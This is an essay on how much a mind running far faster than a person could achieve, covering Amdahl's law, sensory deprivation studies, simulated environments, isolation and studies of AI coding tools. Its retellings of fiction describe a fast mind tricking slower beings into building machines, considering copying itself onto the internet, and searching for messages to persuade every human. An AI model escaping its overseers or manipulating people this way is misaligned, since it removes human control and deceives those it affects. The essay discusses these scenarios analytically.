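Mathematics offers some evidence about much longer spans, though not from a designed experiment. Problem 1 concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every selection from them must have a different sum. Erdős was working on it in 1931, and mathematicians who worked on it occasionally over the next 95 years did not settle it. GPT-6 Astra disproved his conjecture in 27 hours. Bloom could follow the argument and restated it in a form he found more natural, so it does not seem to be beyond human understanding. At k = 1,000, those 95 years would take five weeks. But many people shared the effort, and all of them had other work to do, so their failure doesn't show what one of them would have found in 95 uninterrupted years.

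## How much more could a fast mind get done in a slow world?

A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person will finish a project in a thousandth of the time only if the project consists entirely of thinking. Most projects also involve waiting for something that still takes the usual time, such as a computation, a chemical reaction or another person's reply.

Engineers have the same problem when they speed up one part of a computer, and they use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out the gain. Suppose a project takes a person a time T, and thinking makes up a share p of it. At speed k, the thinking takes pT/k and everything else still takes (1 − p)T. The whole project gets faster by a factor of

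S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k).

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the project that is thinking (p) | Gain at k = 10 | Gain at k = 1,000 | Gain at k = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

If thinking makes up 90% of the work (p = 0.9), a mind running a million times faster than a person finishes the work only about ten times faster, and a mind at k = 1,000 does nearly as well. For a project that takes a person nine weeks of thinking and one week of waiting, a mind at k = 1,000,000 does the thinking in 5.4 seconds and then waits a week, which is about 19,000 years of subjective time.

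### A proof and a drug trial

The gain varies greatly between fields. The durations in the next two examples are assumed, to show how the law works.

Suppose a mathematician takes two years to prove a theorem: 700 days of reading, thinking and writing, 20 days of waiting for computer calculations and 10 days of waiting for colleagues to answer questions. An emulation at k = 1,000 does the 700 days of work in 17 hours but still waits 30 days, so it finishes about 24 times faster than the mathematician. If it didn't need the calculations or the colleagues, it would finish the same day. But if a journal then takes six months to check the proof, the whole process is only 4.3 times faster. Writing the proof in Lean, so that a computer can check it, could remove most of those six months.

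Fast minds could speed up much less of a drug trial. Suppose a team needs two years to design the drug and the trial and to analyse the results, one year to recruit patients, two years to treat and follow them, and one year to get a regulator's decision. At k = 1,000, the team's two years of thinking shrink to less than a day, but the other four years remain. The project therefore takes about four years instead of six, and the speedup can't exceed 1.5 however large k is. If the regulator also employed fast minds, the speedup would be about 2, and the remaining three years would depend on how quickly patients volunteer and their bodies respond.

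Amdahl's law applies only if the fast mind goes through the same steps as the slow one, and often it wouldn't. Suppose a human team would have tested three drugs in turn, over 18 years, before finding one that worked. If the emulation's extra thinking let it choose the right drug first, it would finish in four years, 4.5 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how many experiments thinking can replace.

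### A kilohertz computer

One thought experiment suggests that a fast mind would find programming frustrating, even though the work needs no laboratory or patients.

Engineers copy the circuits of the human cortex using memristors, electronic components that behave somewhat like synapses. They raise the mind in a simulated world where people secretly control many of the other characters. Later, a character tells the mind what it is and shows it how to run a million times faster.

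The mind now lives through a year about every 30 seconds, but its computers have not sped up. A processor running at a billion cycles per second gives it only a thousand cycles per subjective second. It sits in a dark room with a text terminal, because no graphics processor can draw its surroundings fast enough. Compiling even a simple program (translating it into instructions a processor can run) takes a subjective year. The mind could try to copy itself onto the internet, but this would take centuries of subjective time and thousands of graphics processors, and the copy would think no faster than a person.

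Writing needs hardly any computing power. At one book per subjective year, the mind finishes a book every 30 seconds. It can also download text, although a fast connection feels to it like a modem from the early 1990s. It has time to master subjects from cognitive science to marketing. At the end of the story, the mind decides that human brains are easier to change than computers and looks for the message that would persuade each of seven billion people.

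Both the frustration and the productivity are somewhat exaggerated. A small program often compiles in about one outside second, or 12 subjective days rather than a year. Even a kilohertz computer is far better than none, because it does a thousand simple steps per subjective second, while a person with a pencil might need ten seconds for one. The mind could also use thousands of computers at once and would have plenty of time to write software that divides the work between them. Engineers who could build such a brain could presumably also build faster computers from the same components. But some waiting would remain, because the steps of some calculations have to happen in order and programmers often can't tell what a program will do until they run it.

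People would still read the books at human speed. The mind would write about 2,700 a day. If each took ten hours to read, about 3,400 people would have to spend eight hours a day reading to get through every book once.

### A year in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines a real version of a chamber from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and for each day outside, a full year passes for the two people inside, which is equivalent to k = 365.

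Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for the chamber. People inside age normally, so someone who goes in for a few weeks of outside time and comes out with a dozen PhDs has used up the best years of their life. They could have lived the same years outside in more comfort. They must also bring a year's food and every book, tool and spare part they might need. If a researcher's only hard drive fails, or one email would settle a question, the project may stall until the door opens. Nobody outside can tell the researchers that they are reinventing something standard or pursuing a bad idea.

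The chamber would be worth the trouble mainly for people racing against competitors. A hedge fund might pay millions to give its analysts a year's head start, and a software company might send in its programmers to clear a backlog of bugs. But the programmers would come out after one day with a year's worth of changes that other people still had to test, review and send to customers.

Branwen argues that an emulation would escape most of these drawbacks. It could stay in touch with the outside world. At k = 365, a web page that loads in one second would take six subjective minutes, but that is much better than waiting for a door to open. The emulation could work on something else during a delay, or slow to normal speed if it had nothing useful to do. It would run on the ordinary power supply and wouldn't need a year's food. Its body would not age, so it could study for twelve PhDs without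 giving up its youth. He suspects that people who see little advantage in fast minds are picturing someone locked in the chamber.

The chamber does have one advantage over an emulation, because it speeds up everything inside it. Branwen suggests using it to mature wine and cheese, test whether a disc will stay readable for 10,000 years, and run experiments on ageing in primates. A monkey in the chamber would age a year every day, while an emulation studying a monkey outside would have to wait a full year to see the same ageing.

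Switching tasks doesn't shorten this wait, but it can make the wait less wasteful. If every project has the same share of thinking, the number of projects needed to keep a fast mind busy is

n = 1 + k(1 − p)/p.

At k = 1,000, the mind would need about 112 projects with p = 0.9 to fill every gap, or 2,001 drug trials like the one above, where p is a third. With enough projects, it could do 1,000 times as much work as a person who also filled every gap. But each drug trial would still take four years, and someone would have to find patients for all 2,001.

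### Can thinking replace experiments?

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that enthusiasts for superhuman AI greatly overrate thought. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He is responding to a scenario in which an AI works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives by courier proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines.

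Kelly answers that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists need particle colliders for the same reason. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to check it against real cells in real time. Kelly expects advanced AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he thinks little would happen the day after it arrived.

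Yudkowsky had defended nearly the opposite view four months earlier, in a short story called *That Alien Message*. Stars across the sky begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The flickers, read as ones and zeros, form a grid of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. People have an average IQ of 140, and they get ten years to study the grid before the next one comes. They work out that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The second grid shows the objects moving. After the third, people have to make a major change to their theory, and they predict the fifth almost exactly.

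These people turn out to live in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent aliens, who are sending them a video one frame at a time. Half a billion years pass for the humans during three alien days, which makes k about 60 billion. The humans use the time to learn the aliens' psychology and physics, get access to their internet, and trick one of them into mixing proteins that assemble into machines.

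Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. In theory, each bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a few seconds of video contain millions of bits. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

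A story can't show that real data would be so informative, since its author decides what the data contain and which theory is right. This one also gives Kelly some support, because after thinking about the first grid for 20 years, the people still needed the third to correct their theory, and they needed an alien to mix the proteins. Yudkowsky grants that data give no information about a quantity they don't correlate with, so more study of falling apples may reveal very little about why cells age.

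But Kelly overstates his case when he says that much cleverer physicists would learn nothing new without a collider. As Yudkowsky points out, Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them, so part of the work behind general relativity took only thought. A fast mind could also search old data for patterns others had missed, or design one experiment that yielded as much as ten. This would help most in fields with plenty of data and too few people to analyse them, and least where nobody has made the crucial measurement.

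The superintelligence with the webcam is a poor guide to what an emulation could do, because it is an ideal reasoner that wastes almost no evidence. An emulation would think like a human and, like the chemist studying the same ten numbers, might stop making progress long before it had used all the evidence. The people in the story are a better comparison, but there are billions of them and they can argue with one another.

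### One fast mind or a thousand copies

A computer that can run one emulation at k = 1,000 could instead, if it has enough memory, run about a thousand copies at normal speed and get the same amount of thinking done in each outside hour.

The copies have to divide the thinking and sometimes wait for one another, so Amdahl's law applies to the thinking too. Suppose a tenth of it has to be done in order, because each step depends on the one before, and the copies can share the rest perfectly. A thousand copies then finish the thinking only 9.9 times sooner than one person would, while the fast mind finishes it 1,000 times sooner. If the project also includes some outside waiting, so that p = 0.9, the copies finish the whole project 5.2 times sooner and the fast mind finishes it 9.9 times sooner.

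Learning is hard to divide. In one outside day, the fast mind can spend 2.7 years studying a new subject, while each copy can study for only a day. A thousand people who have each read a different chapter of a textbook can't replace one person who understands the whole book. The copies also have to tell one another what they have found. A group of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs, so most pairs would never speak directly.

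For work that divides easily, such as checking a million separate documents, the copies finish as soon as one fast mind would and may do a better job. Each copy can concentrate on its own share, whereas one mind running 2,001 drug trials would have to keep track of them all. The copies can also talk to a thousand people at once without keeping anyone waiting or switching between conversations. They are easier to build as well, because nobody has to make a brain run fast.

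Branwen makes the same comparison with computers. A company could put one server in the chamber for a year, or it could run 365 cheap ones outside for a day. The outside servers are better for guessing passwords, because each can try a different set. The chamber is useful only for calculations that are hard to divide, and he notes that many of the valuable ones already have fast approximate methods.

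Grace reports Hanson's prediction that emulations will run at many different speeds depending on their purpose, so that some live whole lifetimes while others are just beginning a thought. An organisation could run the mathematician in the earlier example at k = 1,000, while running an emulation supervising a drug trial slowly for months and speeding it up when the results came in.

### What happened when coding got faster

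Software companies are a real example of these limits, because they have recently made one stage of their work much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves.

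The table shows the combined effect of all the tools. A commit is a saved batch of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the main code, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Output | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
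| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, but even without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent. Similarly, the number of new apps in app stores grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

If coding became 2.4 times faster and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was roughly 40 per cent of the work behind a release. Making coding instantaneous would then make releases only about 1.7 times as frequent as before. This estimate uses commits to measure coding speed, but they are a loose measure, since a developer can make more commits without doing more useful work.

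Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which extra output from one stage can partly make up for limited human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it makes up for very little. If the first stage speeds up without limit and human effort at the second stays fixed, output from the second rises by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(−1/3),

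where θ is the percentage rise in the second stage's output when the first stage's output rises by 1 per cent. Even with θ = 0.9, the limit is about 2.2. Amdahl's law is more generous because it lets workers spend the time they save on the slower stages.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they were becoming busier. But when Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features, they found no lasting rise in commits. The rise in releases is harder to interpret because it was gradual and might have continued after the study's 30 weeks.

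The slow stages can also change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year, with the help of AI. The company paid for the tools and didn't limit their use, so conditions were unusually favourable. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with use, but the company approached its target only in the tenth month. At most a fifth of the gain came from people working more days.

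Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to check. The share that people later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not suffer noticeably. But He and colleagues counted pull requests rather than releases, so their result doesn't conflict with the smaller gain that Demirer and colleagues found later in the process. The ten-month delay may reflect better models arriving during that time as well as people learning to use them.

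Unlike these tools, an emulated programmer could review and test its own code as fast as it wrote it, and a team of fast minds could review one another's work at the same speed. More of the work would speed up, which raises p, but customers would still try the result at normal human speed.

Branwen points out that when tools keep getting faster and their users don't, the users' share of the total time approaches 100 per cent. Anyone in a hurry then gains more by replacing the users than by improving the tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the announcement, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

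## Would a fast mind be starved of sensation?

A fast mind would still need things to see, hear and feel while it waited for the outside world, and some critics think a lack of sensation would destroy it. People who lie for days without normal sights, sounds and touch can lose concentration and start to hallucinate, and a brain running a million times faster than its eyes and ears might seem certain to do worse.

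Whether a fast mind would be starved of sensation depends on what its makers connect it to. An emulation could run with no input at all. It could be connected to real cameras and microphones, but their input would arrive far too slowly. Or it could have a simulated body in an environment matched to its speed, where input arrives at the normal subjective pace. Arguments about fast minds often treat slow input as no input, and many leave out the matched environment.

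### Thirty frames a second

An ordinary video camera takes 30 pictures a second. At k = 10, an emulation watching through one gets three new pictures per subjective second, and people appear to move at a tenth of their usual speed. The video is jerky, but the emulation can follow it. At k = 1,000, the emulation waits 33 subjective seconds for each new picture, and at k = 1,000,000 it waits more than nine subjective hours.

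A faster camera would make movement look smoother to a fast mind, but no quicker. Specialised cameras can take 30,000 pictures a second, which at k = 1,000 is normal video of 30 frames per subjective second. But someone crossing the room at 1.4 metres per second would advance only 1.4 millimetres per subjective second. At k = 1,000,000, they would advance about 5 millimetres per subjective hour.

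The pictures would also be dark. The eye adds up light over roughly a tenth of a second. At k = 1,000, a tenth of a subjective second lasts a tenth of a millisecond outside, so a lens the size of the eye's would collect a thousandth of the usual light. A sunlit street would look like a dim corridor, and at k = 1,000,000 it would look like a street in moonlight. Bigger lenses would help, and software could brighten the picture, but this would make it grainy.

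The loss of sound would be greater. People hear pitches from about 20 to 20,000 vibrations per second (hertz), and speeding up a mind by a factor of k lowers every pitch it hears by the same factor. At k = 1,000, even the highest audible note drops to about 20 hertz, the bottom of the range, so the human world would be almost silent.

| Input from the physical world | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
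|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective wait between pictures at 30 per second | 0.33 seconds | 33 seconds | 9 hours 16 minutes |
| Camera speed needed for 30 pictures per subjective second | 300 per second | 30,000 per second | 30 million per second |
| Highest audible pitch (20,000 Hz), as the emulation hears it | 2,000 Hz | 20 Hz | 0.02 Hz |
| Light collected per subjective moment | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

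Software could get round the problem with sound by recording a whole sentence and then playing it at its proper pitch. At k = 1,000, a two-second sentence would take 33 subjective minutes to arrive and two subjective seconds to hear.

No such trick works for a physical body. Walking and reaching depend on a loop in which the brain sends a command, the muscles move, and the senses report the movement back. If a robot arm takes a hundredth of a second to start moving, an emulation at k = 1,000 that decides to reach for a cup feels no movement for ten subjective seconds. The reach itself takes half a second, which the emulation experiences as more than eight minutes, so the arm would probably feel paralysed.

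The emulation's programmers decide what it sees between pictures. They could leave it in the dark, or they could keep the last picture in view and let its simulated eyes wander over it, so that the signals to its visual brain kept changing. In the second case, an emulation at k = 1,000,000 could still see, but its view would be very dull, like a single photograph on the wall that is replaced every nine hours.

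### Building a world at the same speed

A fast mind would not have to wait for sensation if its simulated environment ran at the same speed. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom work out what such an environment would require. They distinguish an "adequate" simulation, which gives the emulation enough of the right input to function, from a "convincing" one, which the emulation would find hard or impossible to tell from reality.

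An adequate body is fairly easy to simulate. By 2008 an ordinary workstation could run a model of the human skeleton with 200 bones and more than 300 ways to move. Realistic flesh was much harder. A model of 30 arm muscles took 240 seconds to compute one frame on one processor, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a complete body would need around a hundred trillion calculations per second. They expected new emulations to need some practice before they could use their unfamiliar bodies.

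By one account, existing video-game software might provide adequate surroundings, though it supplies only sight and sound, and a convincing world has to provide for every sense. Lifelike vision needs an estimated 500 to 1,000 trillion calculations per second, although a program that computed only what the retina picks up, in fine detail at the centre and coarsely at the edges, could use fewer. Sound in a room two metres across takes up to 16 trillion. Touch needs few calculations but may need about a thousand updates a second to feel right. Balance is simple, and so is temperature, since the program can assign each object a number. Food is harder because its taste also depends on smell and texture, so the program may need a detailed model of whatever is in the mouth.

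Simulating a world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations per second, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a minuscule fraction of what the brain itself needs. That is true for most of their brain models. A model with simple spiking neurons needs about 10¹⁸ calculations per second, about two thousand times as many as a world that needs 500 trillion. But the crudest model they give an estimate for needs only 10¹⁵, so adding that world would increase the total by half.

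These figures are for k = 1. A world that keeps pace with a faster mind needs k times as many calculations per outside second, so 500 trillion becomes 5 × 10¹⁷ at k = 1,000 and 5 × 10²⁰ at k = 1,000,000. The computation needed for the brain itself rises by the same factor, so the world's share of the total stays the same.

The deadlines are harder to meet than the total. A display that shows 60 frames per subjective second has to produce 60,000 frames per outside second at k = 1,000 and 60 million at k = 1,000,000. At the higher speed, each frame has to be ready in about 17 nanoseconds, or 17 ticks of a one-gigahertz processor. Touch, at a thousand updates per subjective second, needs an update every nanosecond, which is one tick of the same processor.

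Many processors can share the work of drawing one picture, but some steps must happen in order, since a program can't shade a surface before it has worked out which surface is in view. Processors could also work on several frames at once, as an assembly line does with cars, but this produces more frames per second without finishing each one any sooner. People wearing virtual-reality headsets can feel sick if the view lags a few hundredths of a second behind their heads. At k = 1,000,000, a fiftieth of a subjective second is 20 nanoseconds, in which light travels six metres.

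The world therefore has to lose detail past some speed. One proposal would let the mind choose between worlds by changing its own speed. It would have a richly detailed world at human speed, something like a video game at k = 1,000, and little more than a text terminal at k = 1,000,000.

If a fast mind spends part of its day in slower simulated worlds, those worlds use up most of the outside time. Suppose an emulation works at 1,000,000 times real time for 23 hours of each subjective day and spends the remaining hour walking in a simulated park at 1,000 times real time. The 23 hours of work take 0.08 outside seconds and the walk takes 3.6, so its average speed over the day is about 23,000 times real time.

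### The McGill cubicle

The best-known evidence of what happens to a mind deprived of sensation comes from McGill University in Montreal, where the psychologist Donald Hebb had a secret grant from Canada's Defence Research Board, according to *Canada's History*. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that his colleague Woodburn Heron paid students $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. They wore translucent goggles, through which they saw only a foggy glow, and thick gloves under cardboard cuffs. Macmillan's *Sensory Deprivation* adds that they stayed in the cubicle 24 hours a day, apart from meals and trips to the toilet, while a fan and an air conditioner hummed.

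Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. The students did worse on tests of thinking after the isolation than before it. They also found it hard to concentrate, had unusually vivid mental images, and lost track of where they were and what time it was. *The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) also describes childish emotional reactions, hallucinations and altered brain waves.

Light and sound still reached these students, but hardly varied. In his McGill thesis, *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, Doane (1955) proposed that normal perception depends on continual varied input, and that the brain may start producing its own perceptions when that input stops. He saw the same process in patients who hallucinated after surgeons bandaged their eyes, and in amputees. He cited a collection of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93 per cent of cases involved some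 feeling in the missing limb.

If Doane was right, a fast mind that sees a nearly motionless world has reason to worry, because a sharp still picture contains far more pattern than a foggy glow but not much more variety over time.

### The panic button

The McGill students may also have behaved as they thought the experimenters expected. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*, tested this by keeping the frightening preparations but leaving out the deprivation.

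Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a small, well-lit room with comfortable chairs, a sandwich, iced water and about 2,000 sheets of optional sums. They could walk around and hear cars, birds and people talking elsewhere in the building. Ten of them had first met an experimenter in a white coat, answered questions about fainting, passed a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray" and signed a form releasing the hospital from responsibility. These ten also had a red alarm button in the room. The other ten met the experimenter in ordinary clothes and learned that they were the comparison group for a deprivation study.

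Orne and Scheibe then gave them ten tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of deprivation. The students with the alarm button did worse on 13 of the 14 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on six. They also reported more symptoms, such as walls wavering and objects on the desk seeming to move. One student pressed the button, partly because of a "disorganization of senses". The experimenters thought this group seemed almost tortured, while most of the others pottered and did sums.

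The study was small, and its threshold for significance was a lenient 10 per cent. The experimenter also knew which group each student was in, which could have biased the clinical impressions. The study shows that expectation can produce many of the symptoms, but, as Orne and Scheibe acknowledge, it can't show how much of the McGill result was due to expectation, because nobody in it went without sensation. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and Smith kept people in a dark, quiet cubicle for four days and found effects on many aspects of behaviour, but these seemed to depend on many things besides the isolation.

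An emulation would have expectations too, and they might affect how well it coped. An emulation of someone who had read that fast minds go mad might be in more danger than one whose makers had truthfully told it that most people find the first week restful.

### Four days in a blindfold

Hallucinations are harder to explain by expectation alone. In *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 healthy young adults for 96 hours. Photographic paper inside the blindfold would have revealed any peeking. The volunteers could still hear, talk and move around, and some spent eight hours a day on Braille and other work with their fingers.

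Ten of the 13 blindfolded people saw things that weren't there, usually starting after the first day, though a few began within hours. One saw only flashing lights. Another stood in front of what she knew to be a mirror and saw a green face with big eyes. A man out for a walk saw rows of dirt and mounds of pebbles with a stream running between them, and had trouble walking because of these imagined obstacles. None of the 18 people in the comparison groups, who wore no blindfold, saw things that weren't there.

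Most of the blindfolded people who saw images found them pleasant or amusing, and they knew the images were unreal. The images stopped when the blindfold came off, except for one person, who kept seeing them for a few more hours. Everyone had a recorder within reach throughout, which Merabet and colleagues think may have raised the number of reports. Nobody reported a hallucination during a Braille lesson, but people who had lessons hallucinated about as often overall as those who had none. Keeping busy may therefore delay the images without preventing them.

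The brain also adjusts. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* describes similar experiments on 47 sighted people, with several hours of Braille a day. It reports that the part of the brain that normally handles vision quickly began to take part in touch, and that the change was reversible.

Researchers still debate why a visual system deprived of input produces images. One theory is that input from the eyes normally suppresses the brain's spontaneous activity. In *How do the blind 'see'?*, Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) link this spontaneous activity to hallucinations in people who have lost their sight. According to Weizmann USA, the team scanned the brains of five such people as they described what they were seeing.

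### An hour in a tank

Many people now pay to have less sensation. In a flotation tank, they lie on warm, very salty water in darkness and silence, usually for about an hour.

Researchers have tried floatation as a treatment for anxiety. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, gave a one-hour float to 50 people with anxiety or stress disorders, most of whom were also depressed. *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* reports that single floats in such patients have been safe and have brought relief for more than 48 hours. That trial offered 75 anxious and depressed people six sessions, either in a pool or in a reclining chair. Those assigned to weekly floats attended 85 per cent of them, and those who could choose how long and how often to float attended 89 per cent. Attendance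 would presumably have been lower if many had found floating unbearable.

The evidence that floating brings relief is weaker than the evidence that people tolerate the tank. Everyone in Feinstein's study knew what treatment they were getting. *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST* (Jonsson and Kjellgren, 2016) compared 25 people who had twelve floats with 25 on a waiting list, which gives people little hope of feeling better. Orne and Scheibe's point about expectation applies here in the other direction, since people who expect floating to help may report feeling better.

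Still, the tank removes more sensation than the McGill cubicle did, and people come back to it. The main differences are that the session is short, they chose it, and they can get out. In the early 1970s, British security forces in Northern Ireland hooded fourteen detainees, subjected them to continuous loud noise, deprived them of sleep and food, and forced them to stand for hours in painful positions. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled this treatment inhuman and degrading, though not torture. Because the methods were used together, it is impossible to say how much of the harm came from the hoods and the noise.

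### What an emulation would inherit

A faithful emulation would copy the brain's response to missing input. If that response depends on the amount of brain activity that has passed, it would follow subjective time. At k = 1,000, the hour in the tank would take 3.6 outside seconds. Most of the blindfolded volunteers began to hallucinate after a day, which would take 86 outside seconds. If the computer that supplied the emulation's senses needed five minutes to restart, the emulation would be cut off for three and a half subjective days. At k = 1,000,000, the four days of the blindfold experiment would pass in about a third of a second, so a brief cable fault could have the same effect.

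An emulation with no input at all would also be worse off than any of these people. Volunteers in a dark cubicle still feel the bed, their breathing and their hunger, and a living retina sends some signals even in darkness. An emulation whose inputs were all set to zero would be more like someone who had lost every nerve connecting the brain to the body. Doane's amputees are perhaps the nearest comparison, but each had lost only part of a body, and nobody knows what would happen to a mind that had lost the whole body.

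A crude emulation might feel nothing in this state. The neurons in the fruit-fly model described earlier don't fire without input, and a human emulation built the same way might also fall silent. It would then not hallucinate, but only because it lacked the spontaneous activity of real brains.

Programmers would have remedies that doctors lack. The simplest is to pause the emulation automatically whenever its input fails, so that no subjective time passes until the fault is fixed. They could also feed its simulated nerves the faint activity that a resting body produces, or slow the emulation until the cameras could keep up.

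Editing the brain itself would be riskier. In principle, someone could make the visual system less excitable or remove the capacity for boredom. But the parts of a brain develop to work with one another, and the activity that produces hallucinations may also contribute to imagination and dreams. An emulation that could stare at one photograph for nine hours without getting bored might have lost some of the curiosity that made it worth running. Nobody can currently predict the side effects, and finding them by trial and error would mean experimenting on people.

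### How good does the simulated world have to be?

In *Uploading the human mind to a computer*, the neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev (2025) argues that an uploaded brain needs the inputs it always had. Besides the familiar senses, it must be able to move, blink, detect its own heartbeat and set its daily rhythm, among thousands of other things. He thinks the simulation of these inputs must be exceptionally accurate, because even minor distortions could have serious mental consequences. He also thinks researchers have neither the computing power nor the knowledge to build one.

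Some critics have made the related objection that a brain works together with its sense organs and hormones, so nobody could run it faster on its own. But if the body, the hormones and the surroundings are simulated too, the computer can speed them all up together, and the brain has no way to notice. This doesn't answer the objection for an emulation that has to live in the physical world through a robot body.

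Rahnev would accept a simulated world in principle, so his disagreement with Sandberg and Bostrom is about how accurate it must be. They think plausibility matters more than accuracy, and cite an experiment in which people accepted a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to it, and 3 per cent when they were. Rahnev cites sensory deprivation and the mental health problems of people who have trouble sensing hunger, thirst or pain. Those are cases of missing or faint signals, so they are weak evidence about the effects of signals that are present but slightly wrong.

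Sandberg and Bostrom have the better evidence on sight and sound. The body's internal signals are more of a worry, because people can't shut out a heartbeat that feels wrong, and engineers have much less practice at simulating these signals. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that a person in an environment merely adequate for functioning would find it confining or short of stimulation, and they think a convincing one may be necessary for long-term mental health. At k = 1,000, an emulation would spend about 80 years in a crude world that its makers meant to improve after a month.

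## Would a fast mind be alone?

A simulated world can give a fast mind sunlight, food and a comfortable chair, but most of the people it knows are outside that world. When it asks one of them a question, it has to wait while they think and answer at human speed, and at a high enough k the wait could be too long for the friendship to survive.

### When conversation fails

The table shows how long the emulation waits, in subjective time, for ordinary social events.

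| Event in the outside world | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend takes 10 seconds to reply | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes | 116 days |
| A phone call lasts 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 7 days | 19 years |
| A friend answers an email within an hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| A visitor comes every week | 10 weeks | 19 years | 19,000 years |

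A fast mind would first lose ordinary spoken conversation with people. At k = 10, someone talking at 150 words per minute seems to the fast mind to say one word every four seconds. If software plays back whole sentences, they can still converse as if by slow text chat. At k = 1,000, the fast mind waits what feels like nearly three hours for a quick answer, so talking is like exchanging several emails a day with a busy colleague.

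At k = 1,000,000, even corresponding by letter is hardly possible. An 80-year lifetime at this speed takes 42 minutes of outside time. A friend outside who typed a reply every ten seconds for all 42 minutes could send about 250 replies.

The friend wouldn't notice much delay, because the emulation would answer almost at once. But it would have spent 116 days doing other things since the last message, and might have changed its mind or forgotten what the conversation was about.

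The emulation could fill the gaps by talking to more people. If it spends one subjective minute on each message and every reply takes ten outside seconds, it needs about k/6 correspondents to always have something to read. At k = 1,000 that is 167 people, and it hears from each of them about every three subjective hours. This might feel like a lively group chat, although the 167 people would have to do nothing but reply. At k = 1,000,000 it is 167,000 people, and each gets one minute of attention every 116 subjective days. The emulation would have plenty to read but would find it hard to get close to anyone.

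### Would it go mad?

People disagree about whether the lone mind with the kilohertz computer could stay sane. Critics point out that we consider a writer who shuts himself away for two years a strange recluse, and at k = 1,000,000 the mind would spend that long alone in about a minute of real time. They compare its life to years of solitary confinement and expect it to go mad, or at least to stop thinking like a human.

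Defenders say a fast mind's life would be more like living in a basement with an old computer and an internet connection, which some people would enjoy. The mind could read, write and study. It could keep in touch by email, which doesn't need both people to be present at once. It could also slow down whenever it wanted a proper conversation, or have other fast minds for company.

Recluses show that some people can live alone for months or years, and the makers could choose to scan one of them. But few hermits have gone as long as a decade without human contact. A decade takes three and a half days at k = 1,000 and just over five minutes at k = 1,000,000, so their example is little help for a mind meant to run for a month. Hermits are also a biased sample, because those who hated being alone could leave.

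Email is a reasonable answer at k = 1,000 and a poor one at k = 1,000,000, for the reasons in the table. Defenders add that a fast mind could avoid a lot of waiting by taking over the work it was waiting for. Suppose it writes improvements to a free software project, and the volunteers who maintain the project would take years of the mind's subjective time to approve them. The mind could copy the software, spend a few subjective months rewriting it and send everyone the finished version. This would avoid the delay but wouldn't reduce loneliness, and might make it worse, since the mind would otherwise have talked to the volunteers.

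Slowing down works, but it is expensive. If the emulation spends a share s of its subjective time at normal speed with friends and the rest at speed k, its average speed is

1/(s + (1 − s)/k),

which can never exceed 1/s. This is Amdahl's law again, with friends as the part of the job that doesn't get faster.

| Subjective time spent at normal speed | Highest possible average speed |
|---|---|
| One hour a day | 24 |
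| One hour a week | 168 |
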